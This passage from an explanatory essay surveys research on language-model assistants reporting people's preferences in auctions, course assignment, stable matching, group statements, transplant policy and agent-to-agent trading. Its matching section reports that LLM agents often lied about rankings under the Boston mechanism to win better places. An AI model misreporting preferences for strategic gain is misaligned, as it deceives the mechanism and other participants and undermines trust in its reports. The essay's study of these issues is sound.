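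Safety limits can also give users a reason to misreport their preferences. In one of Dube's examples, the best bid is half the user's true value, but a rule caps bids at 40% of the value she states. The user can still get the best bid by overstating her value by 25%. Dube proves that if a limit changes what the assistant does for an honest user but leaves her best outcome within reach, honesty is not her best strategy. Dube also tested language models from five providers under an imposed cap, and on every model honest users could have gained by exaggerating.

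Nadia would gain at most 10p on average by exaggerating. If she honestly says £10, the assistant bids £4 and she gains £2.40 on average, compared with £2.50 from the best possible bid. But people who learn that an assistant discounts what they say may start to exaggerate in ordinary conversation, which would make its other inferences about them less reliable.

### Bidding on bundles through a model

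In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles, because items can be worth more or less together than apart. Six items make 63 possible bundles, and few people could price them all. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) gave each bidder a language model proxy that questions the bidder and reports to the auctioneer.

Each report lists some bundles and their values. Any other bundle counts as worth the same as the most valuable listed bundle it contains. If the list has a tablet at $200 and a tablet with a stylus at $280, then adding earphones leaves the value at $280 until the proxy lists something higher. The auction runs in rounds:

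1. Each proxy submits its list.
2. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each person's price for a bundle is the value that her own proxy has reported for it.
3. Each proxy checks whether its person is happy with her bundle at that price or would rather have another.
4. If everyone is happy, the auction ends. Otherwise, the proxies of the unhappy people revise their lists, and a new round begins.

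This procedure can correct a proxy's omissions. If the proxy has missed a bundle its user wants, the price of that bundle is too low, so the user asks for it and the proxy learns its value.

Huang's team compared several proxies by how many interactions with each person they needed to reach 75% efficiency, which means an allocation worth 75% of the best possible total:

| Proxy | How it learns | Interactions |
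|---|---|---|
| Standard learning algorithm | Asks about values and preferred bundles in a fixed way | 10 |
| Model that chooses questions | Decides which of those questions to ask | About 10 |
| Model that also infers values | Estimates the bundles it has not asked about | 4 |
| The same, with an open question | First asks about the person's preferences in ordinary language | 2 |

The fivefold reduction in interactions came from inferring unstated values and asking one open question, and it applies only to the 75% target. Letting a model choose the questions saved almost no interactions. To reach the best allocation, a hybrid proxy used the model for its first ten steps and then switched to the standard algorithm, while phasing out the model's inferred values. The hybrid improved faster than the standard algorithm at first, but needed about ten more interactions to learn a person's values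 exactly.

The proxies multiplied each inferred value by 0.75 before reporting it. In this auction, people pay what their proxies report, so an overestimate could make someone pay more than a bundle is worth to her. The discount protects her as long as the estimate is no more than a third too high. It also makes the proxy more likely to lose a bundle that she values most, as Nadia's assistant did with its £7 bid. The proxies did not discount values that the person stated herself, so the auction may favour bundles that the proxy happened to ask about.

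GPT-4o-mini simulated all 27 bidders from written descriptions and also powered the proxies, so both sides may have made similar guesses. Gemini 1.5 Flash derived broadly similar values from the same descriptions, which suggests the values were not peculiar to one model. But the descriptions included dollar values for some bundles, and real people may not have such figures ready when someone asks an open question. Each simulated bidder's values also stayed fixed throughout the auction, whereas real people's answers are less consistent.

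Huang and colleagues assume that bidders are honest with their proxies. Because bidders pay what their proxies report, a real bidder could save money by understating her values, as in a first-price auction.

### One paragraph instead of hundreds of answers

Universities face a similar problem when they assign courses, because students care about their whole timetable. Wharton and Columbia Business School use a system called Course Match, in which students score each course and mark pairs that go well or badly together. In a laboratory study, students had trouble with this format and sometimes made mistakes.

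*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lets the student add one paragraph in her own words. She might write that she wants laboratory sections in the morning and only one of two overlapping courses. A language model reads the paragraph and chooses between timetables for her in about 300 comparisons. These choices correct a statistical model of her values that starts from her original scores.

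The language model answered only 72% of the comparisons correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Even so, the student's courses were worth 19.3% more to her on average than those she would have received from her scores alone. In the same simulation, the gain was 14.2% when students answered 20 comparisons themselves. Despite these average gains, the student ended up with a worse timetable in 26% of the runs.

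The researchers then replaced the language model with a program that made random mistakes at a chosen rate:

| Comparisons answered correctly | Change in the value of the student's courses | Students better off |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% | 84.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% | 71.9% |
| 60% | +4.3% | 52.9% |
| 55% | −14.2% | 26.1% |

Random mistakes partly cancel over hundreds of answers, so a fairly inaccurate proxy can still help. Below about 60% accuracy, it did more harm than good. The language model at 72% accuracy also gained less than the program did at 70%, possibly because the model's mistakes were not independent. If it misreads a sentence about laboratory sections, it will get every comparison that depends on that sentence wrong, and asking more questions will not help.

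These students were simulated too. Llama 3.1 8B wrote their paragraphs from numerical values the researchers already had. Every course had unlimited places, so the students never competed for them. The experiment measures how well a proxy serves one student, but it can't show how mistakes about one student affect another.

### Matching people without prices

Many systems match people to places using only rankings. Suppose two trainees in Nadia's department, Ana and Ben, want the same clinic placement, and the only alternative is a ward placement. Both supervisors would rather have Ana. Under a procedure called deferred acceptance:

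1. Each trainee applies to her or his first choice.
2. Each supervisor provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected trainees apply to their next choice, until nobody has anywhere left to apply or everyone has a place.

Ana gets the clinic and Ben gets the ward. This result is stable, meaning nobody would rather be unmatched and no trainee and supervisor would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Trainees also can't gain by misreporting their rankings.

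Now suppose Ana's assistant wrongly reports that she prefers the ward. She gets the ward and Ben gets the clinic, but Ana and the clinic's supervisor would both prefer each other, so the match is stable only according to the submitted rankings. The assistant has to get the order of Ana's preferences right, though it doesn't have to know how strongly she prefers the clinic.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether language models report their rankings honestly. GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash acted for five applicants and five places, such as job seekers and companies, each with assigned preferences. Each agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes it easier to find a lie that improves its match.

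Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every setting, while the rate never exceeded 60% when agents negotiated freely in randomly assigned pairs. On two sets of preferences from earlier studies of people, the agents reported their preferences honestly 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for people. The agents often lied under the Boston mechanism, which makes each acceptance final immediately and can reward lying, and many got a better place by doing so.

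The agents did not always follow their incentives. Top trading cycles in effect lets applicants swap their priorities at different places. Reporting preferences honestly is also the best strategy under this mechanism, but Gemini's rate of honest reporting was mostly between 70% and 90%. GPT-5.2 was less honest when the task described job seekers and companies than when it described school or nursery places, although the rules were the same.

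The 95% figure measures honesty about a ranking that the agent already had. An assistant that had to infer the ranking from conversation could honestly submit the wrong one. With real users, researchers would need to measure separately how accurately the assistant infers the ranking and how honestly it reports it.

### Statements that represent a group

Some group decisions need a short text instead of an allocation, such as a summary of what residents want from their city. Generative social choice uses a language model to write statements for such a text and to predict how much each participant would agree with them. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, add a limit on the statements' total length and allow for errors in the model's predictions.

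In three of their four tests, 80 people shared 160 words, so each person had two words to spend, and a 20-word statement needed ten supporters. The process works like this:

1. The model writes statements that as many people as possible should rate at the highest level.
2. It predicts each person's rating of each statement.
3. If a statement has enough supporters to pay for its length, the process adds it and sets those supporters aside.
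4. When no more statements qualify, the process lowers the required rating and repeats the search among the people who are left.

Each person is assigned one statement to represent them. If the predictions are perfect, no group of ten people would all rate some 20-word statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below it.

The weaker guarantee depends on four kinds of error. The model may misjudge anyone's rating by up to β levels. The statement it writes may win only a fraction γ of the possible supporters, and may satisfy them up to δ levels less than the best statement would. It may also be compared only with statements up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. Boehmer and colleagues prove that, with these errors, no group at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size can have a complaint in which every member's own statement falls more than 2β + δ levels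 short.

Suppose β is 1, δ is 0, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9. A group that needed ten people would now need 14 to be sure of protection, and it would be protected only against a shortfall of more than two levels, which is a weak guarantee on a six-level scale. Much as in the auction bounds, the factor of two arises because the process can underrate the statement a group would like and overrate the one it gets. The researchers also prove that no other process with equally inaccurate predictions can guarantee a shortfall below 2β + δ, so a stronger guarantee requires more accurate predictions.

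Their tests used real people's drug reviews and comments about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o gave the statements average scores of 3.4 to 3.9 and the best alternative in each test 3.1 to 3.3, but none of the people who wrote the texts rated the results. GPT-4o also predicted the ratings during the process, using a different prompt, and the two sets of predictions correlated relatively weakly. At least one set must be fairly inaccurate, so the size of β for these people is unknown.

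### Weighing goals in heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 real people, recruited through academic communities, to compare pairs of possible results of a US heart transplant policy. For example, one policy might add more years of life per donor heart, while another might give more transplants to disadvantaged patients.

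Each participant answered about 40 comparisons, chosen one at a time to narrow down how much weight they gave to each of six goals. On ten further comparisons per person, the weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding comparisons the participant found too close to call. Many of the misses were near-ties. When the researchers accepted any answer that was at most 0.1 worse according to the weights, accuracy rose to 91.2%. No one answered the same question twice, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error came from inconsistent answers.

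Half of the participants also explained their choices in writing. On their validation questions, the weights predicted 82.3% of the answers, and the best language model predicted 79.2% after reading the participant's earlier choices and explanations, a difference of four answers out of 130. The explanations did not improve the predictions, but the test is too small to show that language models predict less accurately than the weights.

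The researchers averaged everyone's weights and trained a policy to allocate hearts according to those averages. In a simulation using patient and donor records from 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing US policy. But a policy that gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life achieved 92%, so most of the improvement did not depend on measuring the weights precisely.

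The average also hides disagreement. Years of life gained had a mean weight of 0.37 (standard deviation 0.17), and survival on the waiting list had a mean weight of 0.28 (standard deviation 0.20). Each person's weights add up to 1, so everyone has the same influence, but nobody can express that they care more about the whole issue than others do. A different group, such as patients on the waiting list, might give different weights.

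### Agents that traded real belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), language models traded real goods on behalf of people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, and at what prices. Each interview lasted less than ten minutes. Agents then negotiated with one another over Slack, with a budget of $100 per person, and could not consult the people they represented. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

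The company also ran three other versions of the market, none of which led to real exchanges. In two of these, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals.

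The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of its deals at 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for Opus. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets before learning which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had each model once in the two mixed markets, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That split could easily be chance, but with so few people it is also compatible with a modest preference for Opus.

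These differences probably reflect bargaining more than inference, because each person's agents worked from the same interview. Anthropic did not measure how accurately the agents inferred people's preferences. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, apparently because it had inferred his taste but not that he didn't need another.

A final check by the user could have prevented that purchase. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people negotiated the sale of a fictional web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, once a pair had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately and proposed a better deal. The new deal replaced the old one only if both sides accepted, which they did 87% of the time. These participants rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point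 scale than those who kept their first deal.

The participants played assigned roles, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would infer lasting personal preferences. But a wrong inference does limited damage, because either person can refuse the new deal and keep the original. The timing of preference collection may also matter. Earlier negotiation software proposed improvements based on preferences people had stated before negotiating. In one study, only three of 14 pairs improved their deal this way, and participants reported that their preferences had shifted during the negotiation.

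### Which data each mechanism needs

The mechanisms differ in what they need to know about each person, and so in the data that could test an assistant's reports:

| Mechanism | What the report must contain | Data to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles | The order of the available places | Rankings or choices between real places |
| Second-price, VCG and bundle auctions | The value of each item or bundle in money | Purchases, or prices stated when honesty pays |
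| Course assignment | The relative value of whole timetables | Choices between complete timetables |
| Representative statements | How strongly the person agrees, on a shared scale | The person's own ratings of the statements |
| Transplant policy | How much of one goal to give up for another | Choices between overall results |

The comparisons that developers collect to train reward models are best suited to the first row. They can show which option someone prefers, but not how much the option is worth to them in money or who cares more about the outcome.

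Reward scores inferred from choices depend on how consistently people choose as well as how strongly they care, so adding scores across people can give careful choosers too much weight. Suppose Nadia and a colleague care equally about getting short answers. Nadia picks the shorter answer 90% of the time, but her colleague clicks carelessly and picks it only 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between the two answers is 2.2 for her and 0.85 for him. A group decision based on the sum would give her about 2.6 times his influence, only because she answered more carefully.

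Choices that involve money put everyone's preferences on one scale, although £10 means more to a poor person than to a rich one. The conversation datasets described earlier contain no such choices, so a designer can't use them to estimate e in an auction.

The reports also need dates because preferences can change. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, covers mechanisms for participants whose private values change over time. These mechanisms typically ask people to report again as their values change. If Nadia's assistant reports for her, it first has to notice that her preferences have changed. An outdated ranking could leave her in the wrong placement for a year, and someone else might have wanted that place.
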